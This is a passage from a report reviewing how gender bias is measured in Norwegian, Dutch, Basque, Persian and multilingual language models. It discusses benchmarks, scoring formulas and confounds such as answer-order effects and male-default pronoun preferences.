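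An occupation counted as female if the model gave "hun" a higher probability than "han". The F1 scores measure how well these classifications match whether women or men hold most of the jobs in each occupation, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | "… is a", all jobs | "… works as a", all jobs | "… is a", jobs held mostly by women | "… is a", jobs held mostly by men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
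| NorBERT2 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| NB-BERT | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| NB-BERT large | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| mBERT | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

The four Norwegian models match the labour market better than the two multilingual ones in both of these templates. mBERT does nearly as well as the Norwegian models on jobs held mostly by men, but it fails on those held mostly by women because it tends to predict "han" ("he") for every job. In the "works as a" template, its score for jobs held mostly by women falls to 0.07.

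The Norwegian models are more biased than mBERT if bias means stereotyped association, because they link women's jobs to women more reliably, but less biased if it means defaulting to male. Touileb and colleagues argue that it is not necessarily a problem for a model to reflect that most Norwegian nurses are women, but that using this to reject male applicants would be harmful. None of the models did well on jobs with a roughly equal gender split, such as doctor (51.6% women in Norway), and most treated these jobs as male.

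The amount of Norwegian text is a confound. NorBERT was trained on about 2 billion words, NorBERT2 on 15 billion and NB-BERT on 18.5 billion, and the scores in the first template rise in the same order. NB-BERT is also not strictly monolingual. *NorBench* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tests for Norwegian models, reports that the smaller version started from mBERT's parameters. Further training on Norwegian raised the F1 score for women's jobs from mBERT's 0.30 to 0.66. Starting from a multilingual model evidently didn't prevent NB-BERT from learning the Norwegian pattern, so mBERT probably scored lower because it had too little Norwegian text.

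Changing the test reversed the ranking. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) replaced the two pronouns with 28 words for people, including "the sisters" and "the uncle", and sorted occupations into female, male and balanced. Its descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that a model puts in the same category as the census. When Samuel and colleagues applied this score to multilingual models, mBERT scored 41.9% and the large XLM-RoBERTa 46.6%, both higher than all four Norwegian models from the earlier study (34.7 to 40.9%).

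The gender that NorBERT2 defaulted to was also inconsistent. With "hun" and "han", it did better on men's jobs in the "… is a" template but better on women's jobs in "… works as a" (0.63 against 0.45). With the 28 words, the women's jobs it correctly identified made up 33.6% of the job list, and the men's jobs only 0.9%. A model that labelled almost every job female would get a similar result. Neither score corrects for how probable each word is in general, so a few common words on the longer word list could have determined which gender scored higher.

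A second score, called normative, is the share of occupations for which a model gives each gender between 45% and 55%. mBERT scored highest, at 24.7%, but Samuel and colleagues warn that its lean towards men seems to distort the measure, so a one-sided model can get a high score.

*NorBench* also reports a better-controlled experiment, in which Samuel and colleagues trained the same BERT-type architecture from scratch on different Norwegian text collections with the same training configuration.

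| Pretraining text | Words | Match with census (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Wikipedia | 180 million | 50.4 |
| Newspapers | 1.7 billion | 49.8 |
| Mixed collection from the National Library | 6.9 billion | 48.8 |
| Web pages | 15 billion | 39.3 |
| Public-domain texts | 660 million | 38.2 |
| All combined | about 25 billion | 39.4 |

Changing only the source of the text changed the score by 12 points, as much as the range among the published Norwegian and multilingual models. More text didn't help, since the smallest corpus gave the best match. Samuel and colleagues suggest that encyclopedias and newspapers describe people and their jobs more factually. Apparently only one model was trained on each corpus, so some of the differences may be due to the seed. But with about 400 occupations on the list, a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which ones were chosen.

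This experiment also allows a rough comparison of a monolingual and a multilingual model trained on the same source. mBERT learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages and the Wikipedia-only model from Wikipedia in Norwegian, and the Norwegian model scored 8.5 points higher. The two models also differ in architecture and training recipe, but the result suggests that training only on Wikipedia doesn't prevent a model from learning which jobs women and men do. That counts against the idea that mBERT's low Dutch scores come from its source alone.

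The newest Norwegian comparison, Sjåvik and Touileb's (2025) *Ableism, Ageism, Gender, and Nationality bias in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models*, uses chat-style prompts and includes larger models. It asked GPT-4, Llama 3 and four Norwegian models to complete sentences with a positive, negative or neutral option. Most of the models handled gender better than age, disability or nationality. For those other three categories, when the models had to choose the group, GPT-4 showed the strongest correlation between the group and the tone of the answer, at 0.29, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for two Norwegian models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. The Norwegian models may only look fairer because they often failed to follow the instruction to pick one option, and a model that answers partly at random will show little correlation.

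## Native-language models built on English ones

A model that writes fluent Dutch may have learned mostly from English text. Pretraining a large model from random parameters is expensive, and there is far less Dutch text than English, so developers often adapt a mainly English model instead. The adapted model starts with all of the original model's parameters, including any associations they encode between gender and jobs. Further training changes these associations to an unknown degree.

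### Where the Dutch models come from

GEITje is Mistral 7B trained further on Dutch text from books, forums, Wikipedia and web pages. *Fietje* (2024) describes a smaller model of the same kind. It is based on phi-2, a mainly English model with 2.7 billion parameters, and was trained further on 28 billion tokens of Dutch web text.

Wietse de Vries and Malvina Nissim made a Dutch GPT-2 by "recycling" the English one. They gave the model a Dutch vocabulary and trained new vectors for it, at first leaving the rest of the English network unchanged.

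The original RobBERT was trained from random parameters, but Pieter Delobelle and François Remy made the 2023 versions by converting English RoBERTa models to Dutch, which avoided much of the computation needed for training. Bias results for the original therefore don't apply to RobBERT-2023.

In 2025 a researcher tested RobBERT-2023 with a Dutch version of HONEST, which counts hurtful words in a model's completions of sentences about different groups. About 4.3% of the completions were hurtful. Derogatory words made up 4.17% of completions about non-binary people, versus an average of 2.58% for other gender identities. The rate of negative stereotypes about jobs was 1.7% for both men and women. The test didn't include the original RobBERT or English RoBERTa, so it can't show whether building the Dutch model from an English one brought in English bias.

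### GPT-NL, a Dutch and English model trained from scratch

GPT-NL is the largest attempt so far to build a Dutch model that is not based on an English one. The research organisation TNO is developing it with SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to TNO's project web page, *GPT‑NL*, training "entirely from scratch" keeps the model from inheriting data of unclear origin.

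*System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 26 billion parameters, started from random values and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens between June and December 2025. It describes the architecture as based on Google's Gemma 3, while slides from GPT-NL (2026) name Llama 3. The team reused only the network design and took no trained parameters from either model.

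GPT-NL, however, is not a monolingual model. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) lists the text the team collected. The percentages here are calculated from its token counts.

| Text | Tokens (billions) | Share of total (%) | Share without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, public | 36 | 7 | 12 |
| Dutch, licensed | about 25 | 5 | 8 |
| English | 207 | 38 | 65 |
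| German and Danish | 48 | 9 | 15 |
| Programming code | 232 | 42 | – |

The data contains more than three times as much English as Dutch, although GPT-NL had promised an even split in an earlier presentation. The final training mix may contain more Dutch than the table suggests, because the team repeated some collections more often than others. Even without that repetition, Dutch makes up a far larger share than it does in Llama 2's data.

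Some of the Dutch text also has foreign origins. It includes 6.2 billion tokens of YouTube transcripts that the team machine-translated from English and Spanish. Another 1.3 billion tokens are facts from the Wikidata database, turned into sentences that Microsoft's Phi-4 model then rephrased. Together, these sources make up about an eighth of the Dutch total.

The register of GPT-NL's training text is also unusual. Municipal council documents make up 14.1 billion tokens, more than a third of the public Dutch text. The archive collections are at least 100 years old, and van Oort and colleagues kept them for their historical value although they found a lot of harmful content in them. About three quarters of the English text comes from public-domain books and historical American newspapers. If GPT-NL linked women with housework, the source could be a newspaper from 1900 in either language.

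Researchers can search the public part of the corpus for such a source, but the team publishes only metadata for the licensed part, which is about 40% of the Dutch text and includes the newspapers. GPT-NL therefore only partly meets the requirement that its training text be open to inspection.

A few organisations received a beta version of GPT-NL in February 2026. In TNO's progress report from that month, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the team expected to give researchers access in the second half of the year. The Dutch national library, KB, which is testing the beta, later said the public launch would be at the end of the year. In late September, Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) described continuing work with partners but no launch, and the public version had apparently not appeared by early December.

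The team screened the training text for harmful and biased material and planned to repeat high-risk collections less often. No published test seems to have measured gender bias in the model itself. Once researchers have access, they could run the Dutch sentence pairs on it, but they would be measuring a model that learned from both Dutch and English.

### GEITje against Mistral

Comparing GEITje with Mistral should show the effect of the added Dutch text, because the two models have the same design and size. This makes them better matched than most pairs of released models.

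For *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, Strazda and Spanakis gave both models each sentence pair in a prompt like the one BLOOM's developers used. The prompt asks the model, in Dutch, to choose between "Sentence A is more likely" and "Sentence B is more likely". Two other versions tell the model to answer as if it were "a bad, mean person" or "a good, kind person". The table gives the stereotype scores.

| Prompt | GEITje, all pairs | GEITje, gender | Mistral, all pairs | Mistral, gender |
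|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 85.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Bad, mean person | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| Good, kind person | 53.1 | 52.7 | 22.2 | 24.1 |

Without a persona, GEITje scores about 25 points higher than Mistral, both overall and on gender. Strazda and Spanakis suggest that training on Dutch text could have amplified cultural stereotypes, though they call this speculative.

A simpler possible explanation is that, as the paper describes the prompt, sentence A is always the stereotyped one. Language models often favour an answer because of its position or label, and a model that favoured A for that reason would get a high stereotype score even if it had no stereotypes.

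A rough calculation shows how strong this habit would have to be. Suppose a model picks A automatically in a share $b$ of the pairs and judges the others by their content, choosing the stereotyped sentence in $s$ percent of those. Its score is then

$$F=100\,b+(1-b)\,s$$

If GEITje had no stereotypes ($s=50$), it would score 85 by picking A automatically in 70% of the pairs. If it had the same stereotypes as Mistral, and Mistral's 59.7 contained no order effect, it would reach the same score by doing so in 63%.

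A preference for option A should affect all nine kinds of bias about equally, whereas real stereotypes should vary in strength between them. GEITje's scores fit the preference explanation well, ranging only from 79.3 for disability to 88.9 for physical appearance. A chi-square test of the spread across categories gives about 4.6 for GEITje; the expected value would be 8 if the true rate were the same in every category. RobBERT's scores on the same pairs range from 45.3 to 81.0 and give 44. Mistral's scores are also even (chi-square about 5.9), so its score of 59.7 may contain an order effect too.

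The "good, kind person" prompt lowered GEITje's score to 53.1, which is evidence against the simplest form of the order explanation, that GEITje picks A regardless of the prompt. GEITje may have detected the stereotypes and avoided them. But rewording a prompt can also change which position a model picks more often, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations because the answer order was fixed. Mistral's 22.2 could likewise mean that it rejected most of the stereotypes or that the new wording made it pick B more often.

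### How swapping the order would settle it

The remedy is to run every pair again with the stereotyped sentence in position B. In this table, the first column of scores matches GEITje's actual result, and the second is hypothetical.

| What drives the answers | Stereotyped sentence first | Stereotyped sentence second |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes only | 85 | 85 |
| Order only | 85 | 15 |
| Both | 85 | 45 |

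In the model above, the score with the stereotyped sentence second is $L=(1-b)\,s$. Subtracting it from $F$ leaves only the order effect, so both unknowns can be recovered:

$$b=\frac{F-L}{100},\qquad s=\frac{L}{1-b}$$

In the mixed case, $b$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 75. Averaging the two orders would give 65, which understates the stereotyping because the automatic answers pull the average towards 50. The calculation assumes that the model has the same preference for A in both runs.

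Researchers could also compute the probability that GEITje and Mistral each assign to the two sentences, instead of having the models choose between options. This is possible because both models are open, and Rowe and colleagues did the same for other left-to-right models. The order of the sentences would then not affect the scores, although word frequency would.

If GEITje still scored much higher than Mistral, the extra stereotypes would not necessarily come from the Dutch text. Mistral may have learned them from English text but been too weak in Dutch to apply them to Dutch sentences. The added Dutch text would improve GEITje's Dutch, and stereotypes learned from English could then show up in its Dutch answers. Both models could be run on the English pairs to check this. If Mistral favored a stereotyped sentence in English but not in Dutch, and GEITje favored it in both, GEITje's better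 Dutch would be a plausible explanation for the difference.

### Latxa against Llama 2

The comparison of the Basque model Latxa with Llama 2 avoids the problem of answer order because the models answered in their own words. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* asked them to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off, varying the friend's country of origin and pronoun ("he", "she", "they" or "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun). With three wordings and 50 repetitions of each combination, every model answered 15,000 prompts for each country where the friend might be living. Another language model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 groups.

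One of the bias measures was the distance from an even split. With four pronouns, each should account for a quarter of the suggestions in a job group. If $p_i$ is the actual share of pronoun $i$, the distance for that group can be written as

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}(p_i-0.25)^2}$$

If "he" accounts for 30% of the suggestions in a group and the other three pronouns share the rest equally, the distance is 0.058. If "he" accounts for 45%, the distance is 0.231, four times as large, which matches the largest gap reported between Llama 2 and Latxa. Latxa often suggested work as a waitress or cleaner for "she" and as a manager or engineer for "he".

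The researchers suggest that a model trained on a gender-neutral language such as Basque may amplify gendered assumptions when it works in a language with grammatical gender. But their prompts are in English, which has almost no grammatical gender either, so the result only weakly supports this idea.

It is also unclear whether Basque text was the cause. Training on Basque may have made Latxa worse at English, and a weaker model may rely more on the pronoun because it makes less use of the rest of the prompt. Small samples can also inflate the measure. If a job group contained only four suggestions and pronouns made no difference, the suggestions would be split evenly among the pronouns less than 10% of the time. A model that gave fewer usable answers could therefore look more biased by chance.

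Further training can also have the opposite effect. Alpaca, a third model in the study, is a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions, and its suggestions were more evenly balanced than Llama 2's. So a change in bias after further training does not by itself show that the language of the added text caused it. To isolate the effect of Basque, researchers would have to train another copy of Llama 2 on the same amount of new English text and compare it with Latxa. GEITje needs the same control, with Mistral as the base model.

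Prompting Latxa in Basque would show whether it also has these associations in the language it was adapted to. Basque has no separate words for "he" and "she", so the prompts would need words such as "woman" and "man", or names.

### Gender bias inside the Dutch GPT-2

Scores alone can't show whether an adapted model still uses what its English parent model learned. In *Causal Methods for a (Mechanistic) Understanding of Gender Bias*, De Jong, van der Wal and Zuidema looked for the parts of the Dutch GPT-2 that link job titles to pronouns. They examined its 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

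Their method, causal mediation analysis, changes one head at a time. For example, a model can continue "The nurse said that" with "he" or "she". The tester replaces "nurse" with "man" and records one head's output, then runs the original sentence again with that head forced to produce the recorded output. If "he" becomes much more probable, the head carries gender information from the job title to the pronoun.

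De Jong and colleagues translated the English test sentences with Google Translate and checked them by hand. The heads they identified closely matched those earlier research had found in the small English GPT-2. This is good evidence of inheritance, since there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random parameters to use the same heads.

Despite the match, the stereotypes themselves may come from Dutch text. A head can carry the information that a word is associated with women, but the association may be stored in the word's vector. De Vries and Nissim trained new vectors for the Dutch vocabulary, so the Dutch GPT-2 could have learned from Dutch text that nurses tend to be women and still have used a head from the English model to choose "zij". To find out which language the stereotypes come from, researchers could test the model on jobs that are stereotyped differently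 in the Dutch and English training texts and see which pattern it follows.

De Jong and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by retraining only the ten heads with the strongest effect. They translated 1,717 English sentences with gendered pronouns and added a copy of each with the pronouns' gender swapped, which gave 3,434 sentences. Retraining reduced gender bias with little damage to the model's general ability to predict Dutch text. How well this works for job titles with female endings is less certain, because changing "zij" (she) to "hij" (he) in a sentence that contains "verpleegster" (female nurse) does not make the sentence about a male nurse.

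## Multilingual models tested in several languages

A researcher can also compare Dutch with English by giving one multilingual model the same questions in both languages. The parameters, pretraining text and fine-tuning are identical in both runs, which removes most of the confounds in comparisons between models. If the model gives more stereotyped answers in Dutch, that is a problem for people who use it in Dutch, whatever the cause.

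Testing a multilingual model in several languages can't show why its bias differs between them. Suppose a model gives 60 stereotyped answers to 100 Dutch questions and 55 to the English versions. Its Dutch training text may contain stronger stereotypes than its English text. Or all the stereotypes may come from English text, and the developer may have fine-tuned the model to avoid them only in English. The model may also be less accurate in Dutch and default to stereotypes when it misinterprets a question. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the training text, as they did with the matched bilingual models.

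Studies also differ in which parts of a test they put in another language. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) keeps the request in English and tells GPT-5 mini to answer in one of 15 other languages. This isolates the effect of the response language and avoids translated prompts, but it differs from ordinary use, since Dutch users, for example, normally ask their questions in Dutch too. The audits below change the language of the whole test.

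### Dutch and English answers in MBBQ

*MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) adapts the BBQ question-answering test to Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. It keeps only stereotypes that native speakers recognised in all four languages, including English, so that any difference between languages would come from the model and not from the culture. It leaves out race, religion and nationality, along with questions that use people's names.

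After these checks, 25 of BBQ's 50 gender templates remained in Dutch and Spanish, and 24 in Turkish. For sexual orientation, 25 templates remained in Dutch but only six in Turkish. Gender stereotypes seem more widely shared across these languages than stereotypes about gay people.

Each question also has a control version, in which two first names of the same gender, such as Emma and Julia, replace the people in the scene. No stereotype applies to them, so the control measures whether a model can do the task. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested seven chat models and dropped Falcon and WizardLM, which did no better than chance or barely better. Of the remaining five, only Aya is known to have been deliberately trained on multiple languages.

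The test has one bias score for ambiguous contexts, where "unknown" is the right answer, and another for clear ones:

$$\text{bias}_A=\frac{n_{\text{biased}}-n_{\text{counter}}}{n_{\text{ambiguous}}}\qquad \text{bias}_D=\frac{c_{\text{biased}}-c_{\text{counter}}}{n_{\text{clear}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{biased}}$ and $n_{\text{counter}}$ are the numbers of answers that fit the stereotype and go against it. For clear contexts, $c$ is the number of correct answers, counted separately for scenes where the truth fits the stereotype and scenes where it doesn't. The score for ambiguous contexts is BBQ's original score in a simpler form. The paper describes the score for clear contexts as a difference in accuracy, but its formula gives half that difference. If a model gets 45 of 50 stereotypical scenes right and 40 of 50 opposite ones, the accuracies differ by ten points, but the score is 5%.

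All five models had a higher ambiguous score in Dutch than in English, though the difference was negligible for Llama 2. The table combines all kinds of bias. The "lean" columns, calculated here from the published figures, divide the bias score by the share of answers other than "unknown". They show how strongly a model favours the stereotype when it names somebody.

| Model | "Unknown", English (%) | "Unknown", Dutch (%) | Bias, English (%) | Bias, Dutch (%) | Lean, English (%) | Lean, Dutch (%) |
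|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 18.1 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.2 | 82.1 | −1.1 | 0.4 | −6.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 | 58.2 | 39.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Mistral | 79.7 | 73.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Zephyr | 50.1 | 24.9 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 16.4 |

Zephyr's bias score is almost four points higher in Dutch because it answers "unknown" half as often in that language. When it gives another answer, it favors the stereotype about equally in both languages. Mistral shows the same pattern with smaller differences. GPT-3.5 does not, but neither of its bias scores differs significantly from zero.

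The control questions support this reading. All five models also chose "unknown" less often in Dutch than in English when the scene contained only two names. Zephyr chose it in 31.4% of the ambiguous Dutch controls and 53.5% of the English ones. Its tendency to name somebody in Dutch therefore has little to do with stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues suspect that safety training affected Llama 2's results, because the model sometimes refused to answer and they counted refusals as "unknown". If that training was mostly in English, it would explain why Llama 2 gave so many more "unknown" answers in English.

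Zephyr and the Mistral model in the table are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. Their leans in Dutch are similar, but their bias scores are 12.3% and 5.0%, respectively. The choice of fine-tuning apparently affected the Dutch score more than switching from English to Dutch affected either model's score. The comparison is approximate because the two models may start from slightly different versions of Mistral and the scores cover slightly different sets of questions.

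The bias score shows how often Zephyr gives a stereotyped answer in Dutch. The lean is more informative about whether the model learned stronger stereotypes from Dutch text, and it gives no sign that this happened.

Only 528 of the 10,072 questions concern gender, so it has little weight in these totals. The paper shows the gender scores only in charts. In clear contexts, it reports significant age and gender bias in one or two models per language, mainly Mistral and Zephyr. In ambiguous contexts, it highlights bias concerning physical appearance, age, disability and social class, but not gender. The gender set is also too small to detect modest differences between languages. On its 264 ambiguous questions, half of the set, a model that always named one of the two people at random would have a standard error of about six points. The largest gap between Dutch and English in the table is under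 four points.

### EuroGEST and the male default

EuroGEST covers only gender, in 30 languages. It is based on 3,565 English statements about 16 stereotypes, seven about women (for example, that they are emotional or neat) and nine about men (for example, that they are leaders or childish). Rowe and colleagues machine-translated the statements, discarded translations with low quality estimates, and had professional translators check 100 sentences in each language.

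The statements are in the first person, and the Dutch "Ik ben emotioneel" ("I am emotional") doesn't show whether the speaker is a woman or a man. The Dutch test therefore follows each statement with "zei hij" or "zei ze" ("he said" or "she said"), or with "zei de man" or "zei de vrouw" ("the man said" or "the woman said"). This order rules out the plural sense of "ze", because "they said" would be "zeiden ze". It also suits left-to-right models, because the statement comes first and is identical in both versions, so any difference in probability comes from the words that identify the speaker.

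English works the same way as Dutch, so the two are easier to compare with each other than with Slovak. In Slovak, the adjective changes with the speaker's gender, so the test measures the probability of the adjective's ending inside the statement.

Rowe and colleagues' ratio of masculine rates only partly corrects for the male default. A model that chooses the masculine version 60% of the time for male stereotypes and 40% for female ones has a ratio of 1.5. A model with a strong male default that chooses it 90% and 80% of the time has a ratio of only 1.125. In both models, the odds of a masculine choice are 2.25 times as high for male stereotypes as for female ones, rising from 40 to 60 up to 60 to 40 in the first model and from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1 in the second.

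A model with a strong male default looks less stereotyped than it is, because its masculine rate has little room to rise. If "hij" is more dominant in a model's Dutch than "he" is in its English, the Dutch ratio will be lower even when the stereotypes are equally strong. Comparing odds instead of rates would avoid this.

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and the European models EuroLLM and Salamandra. In every language, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, professional leaders. The charts for individual languages, including Dutch and English, show ratios on a scale from 0.9 to 1.8, so no model chose the masculine version more than 1.8 times as often for male stereotypes as for female ones.

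In EuroGEST, ratios rose with model size and were generally higher in officially supported languages, which suggests that a model shows its stereotypes more clearly in languages it knows better. A small model with a lower ratio in Dutch than in English may therefore just be worse at Dutch, not less biased in it. Control questions like those in MBBQ would help distinguish the two, but EuroGEST has no equivalent.

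### Six models and human personality scores

A score above zero doesn't show whether a model exaggerates differences between the sexes or merely reflects what people report about themselves. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models' ratings with people's ratings of themselves. The researchers told each of six models, in English, Korean, Japanese or Chinese, that it had just decided to hire "Candidate A", and gave only the candidate's sex. The model then rated the candidate on the 100 statements of HEXACO, a standard personality questionnaire. The human scores come from an earlier study in which 347,192 people in 48 countries rated themselves on the same statements.

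The main results concern emotionality, which combines fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The measure is Cohen's $d$, the average score for women minus the average for men, divided by the standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{M_{\text{female}}-M_{\text{male}}}{(SD_{\text{female}}+SD_{\text{male}})/2}$$

The human value for each language's country appears in the column heading. Choi and colleagues had no figures for mainland China, so they used Hong Kong's. The averages were calculated for this report.

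| Model | English (US 0.98) | Korean (Korea 0.41) | Japanese (Japan 0.47) | Chinese (Hong Kong 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| *Average of these three* | *1.35* | *1.20* | *1.29* | *1.22* |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
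| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Claude's score of 2.04 in Korean is five times the Korean human value, and the models' scores span a range 2.5 times as wide as that of the 48 countries. Choi and colleagues describe this as amplification across languages. But the average for the three American models is highest in English. GPT's score nearly halves when the prompt is in Korean and Gemini's also falls, while only Claude's is higher in Korean than in English. The ratios to the human value rise outside English mainly because the human values are lower there.

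The factor of five is also hard to interpret because the standard deviation for people measures how much individuals differ, while for a model it measures how much its answers vary when Choi and colleagues repeat the same prompt 400 times. In an invented example, women score 0.2 points higher than men on the questionnaire's scale and individuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, so $d$ is 0.4. A model with the same 0.2-point gap but a standard deviation of 0.1 across its repeated answers would have a $d$ of 2.0, five times the human value, because its answers are more consistent. Comparing the gaps in points on the scale would show how much of the effect comes from a larger gap between women and men.

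Claude rated women higher than men on all 16 emotionality statements in Korean, so the direction of its result is more certain than the size. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's rating of a stranger differs from a person's description of themselves, and they call the human values a reference for magnitude.

Low scores for the Asian models need similar caution. To prevent rote answers, the researchers changed the meaning of the numbers on the rating scale from run to run, so that 1 might mean strong agreement in one run and something else in the next. A model that did not follow these changes would give partly random answers, which would push $d$ towards zero. HyperCLOVA X shows signs of this, since its scores are close to zero in every language and the statements on which it separated women from men most in English were unrelated to those in Japanese. It may have no strong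 stereotype about emotionality or may just be worse at the task. A control like MBBQ's, using statements with obvious answers, could show which explanation is right.

According to the paper, information about a successful candidate usually weakens people's stereotypes but did not weaken the models' stereotypes. But every prompt included the hiring decision, so there are no results without it for comparison. Claude's score might have been even higher if the prompts had left it out.

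This audit also uses each language to represent one country, although English is also spoken outside the United States. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) separates language from country by collecting posts in their original language and comparing countries that share a language. Its English gender data contain 250 positive and 250 negative items from each of two countries. A Dutch version could compare the Netherlands with Flanders, where writers use female job titles more often.

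### Names in Persian and English

Persian has no separate words for "he" and "she", so testers can't compare pronouns. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models to suggest a first name for someone with a given job, field of study, favourite colour or sport. They ran each of 96 prompts 100 times in Persian and 100 times in English, and used name databases to classify the suggestions as male or female.

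The paper's abstract reports greater gender disparities in Persian than in English in all four areas. Its results section introduces a gender skew index and reports that three of the four models scored higher in English. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. If $p_i$ is the share of female names for the $i$-th of $N$ jobs or other categories, the index is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|2p_i-1|$$

It is 0 when every category has equally many female and male names, and 1 when every category gets names of only one gender.

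Both statements can be true if they refer to different kinds of bias. For example, a model might suggest 100% female names for nurses and none for engineers in English, but 60% and 10% in Persian. The average share of female names would be 50% in English and 35% in Persian, so the male default would be stronger in Persian. But the index would be 1 in English and 0.5 in Persian, because the model separates the two jobs completely in English. Kalhor and Bahrak found fewer female names in Persian for most fields of study, which fits this explanation. The index alone doesn't measure stereotyping, since a model that suggested 30% female names for every job would score 0.4.

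The names are a confound, because the models had to suggest Persian names in Persian and English names in English. Many English female names, such as Violet and Ruby, are also colours or suggest them, which could make the answers about favourite colours look more female. The classification was also less reliable in Persian. The two databases disagreed on 13.2% of the Persian names and 3.5% of the English ones. In a manual check of 200 names, the better database was right 95% of the time for Persian and 98% for English. An error rate of 5% lowers the index of a completely one-sided category from 1 to 0.9, so misclassification could explain a small difference between the languages but not a large one.

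### Adding the opposite statement

A model may assign a higher probability to a sentence about girls because of the stereotype in it, or because it assigns "girls" a higher probability in that kind of sentence whatever follows. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, separate these causes by testing every stereotype together with its opposite. They illustrate the problem with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average log-probability per token of each statement's ending.

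| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

An ordinary minimal pair with "good at math" gives a difference of −0.33, which would suggest that the model favours girls. The same method with "bad at math" gives −0.48, which would suggest that the model associates girls more with being bad at it. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.15, so the model associates boys slightly more with being good at math. Across the models and languages in the study, the two pairs gave contradictory results like these for 17 to 30% of stereotypes.

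To compare languages, Stepanova and colleagues turn these numbers into a measure of mutual information, which is how much knowing the group helps to predict the ending. They consider only the two endings. If $x_g$ and $y_g$ are the average log-probabilities of the stereotyped ending and its opposite for group $g$, the probability of the stereotyped ending is

$$q_g=\frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g}+e^{y_g}}$$

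In the example, this is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls. The uncertainty about the ending, in bits, is $H(z)=-z\log_2 z-(1-z)\log_2(1-z)$ when the stereotyped one has probability $z$. Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from knowing the group. With $K$ groups and an average probability $p$, it is

$$I=H(p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}H(q_g)$$

The measure is zero if all groups have the same probability, and 1 bit if one of two groups always gets the stereotyped ending and the other never does. The maths example comes to about 0.001 bits, a very weak association.

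The study takes its English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese test sentences from BiasShades, a collection of stereotypes in 16 languages. Stepanova and colleagues had language models write paraphrases and opposites of these sentences, then asked native speakers to check samples. At least 91% of the paraphrases and 93% of the opposites passed in every language.

They found few significant differences between languages for gender. This suggests that some differences in simpler tests come from a general preference for one group's name, which may vary with word frequency and tokenization. The evidence for equal stereotyping is limited, however, because each language has only about 176 stereotypes on average, and not all of them concern gender. Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of an association, so a model that linked being good at maths with girls in Russian and with boys in Spanish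 could get the same score in both.

Stepanova and colleagues count EuroGEST among the tests with only one contrast. Its individual sentences do have only one, but its ratio compares male with female stereotypes, so a general preference for "he" partly cancels out in the ratio too.

### Whether English associations carry over

If English text makes up most of a model's training data, the model may answer in Dutch with associations it learned from English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined whether models internally represent words in English before producing text in other languages, including Dutch. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector from a middle layer to word probabilities as if the model had to answer at that point. For words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, the middle-layer vectors were often closest to the English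 word, and the word in the target language appeared only in later layers.

The researchers also changed the models' output by adding a vector to the internal state. This worked better with vectors computed from English text, even when the model was reading and writing another language. The English-based representation in the middle layers therefore affects the output and is not just a way of describing what those layers contain.

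The experiment didn't measure gender bias, and it doesn't show which language an association comes from. A model might represent "verpleegkundige" as close to "nurse" and still have learned from Dutch text that nurses tend to be women, since both languages can add to what it knows about a shared concept. Shared representations make it easier for English stereotypes to carry over into Dutch, but they also allow transfer from Dutch to English.

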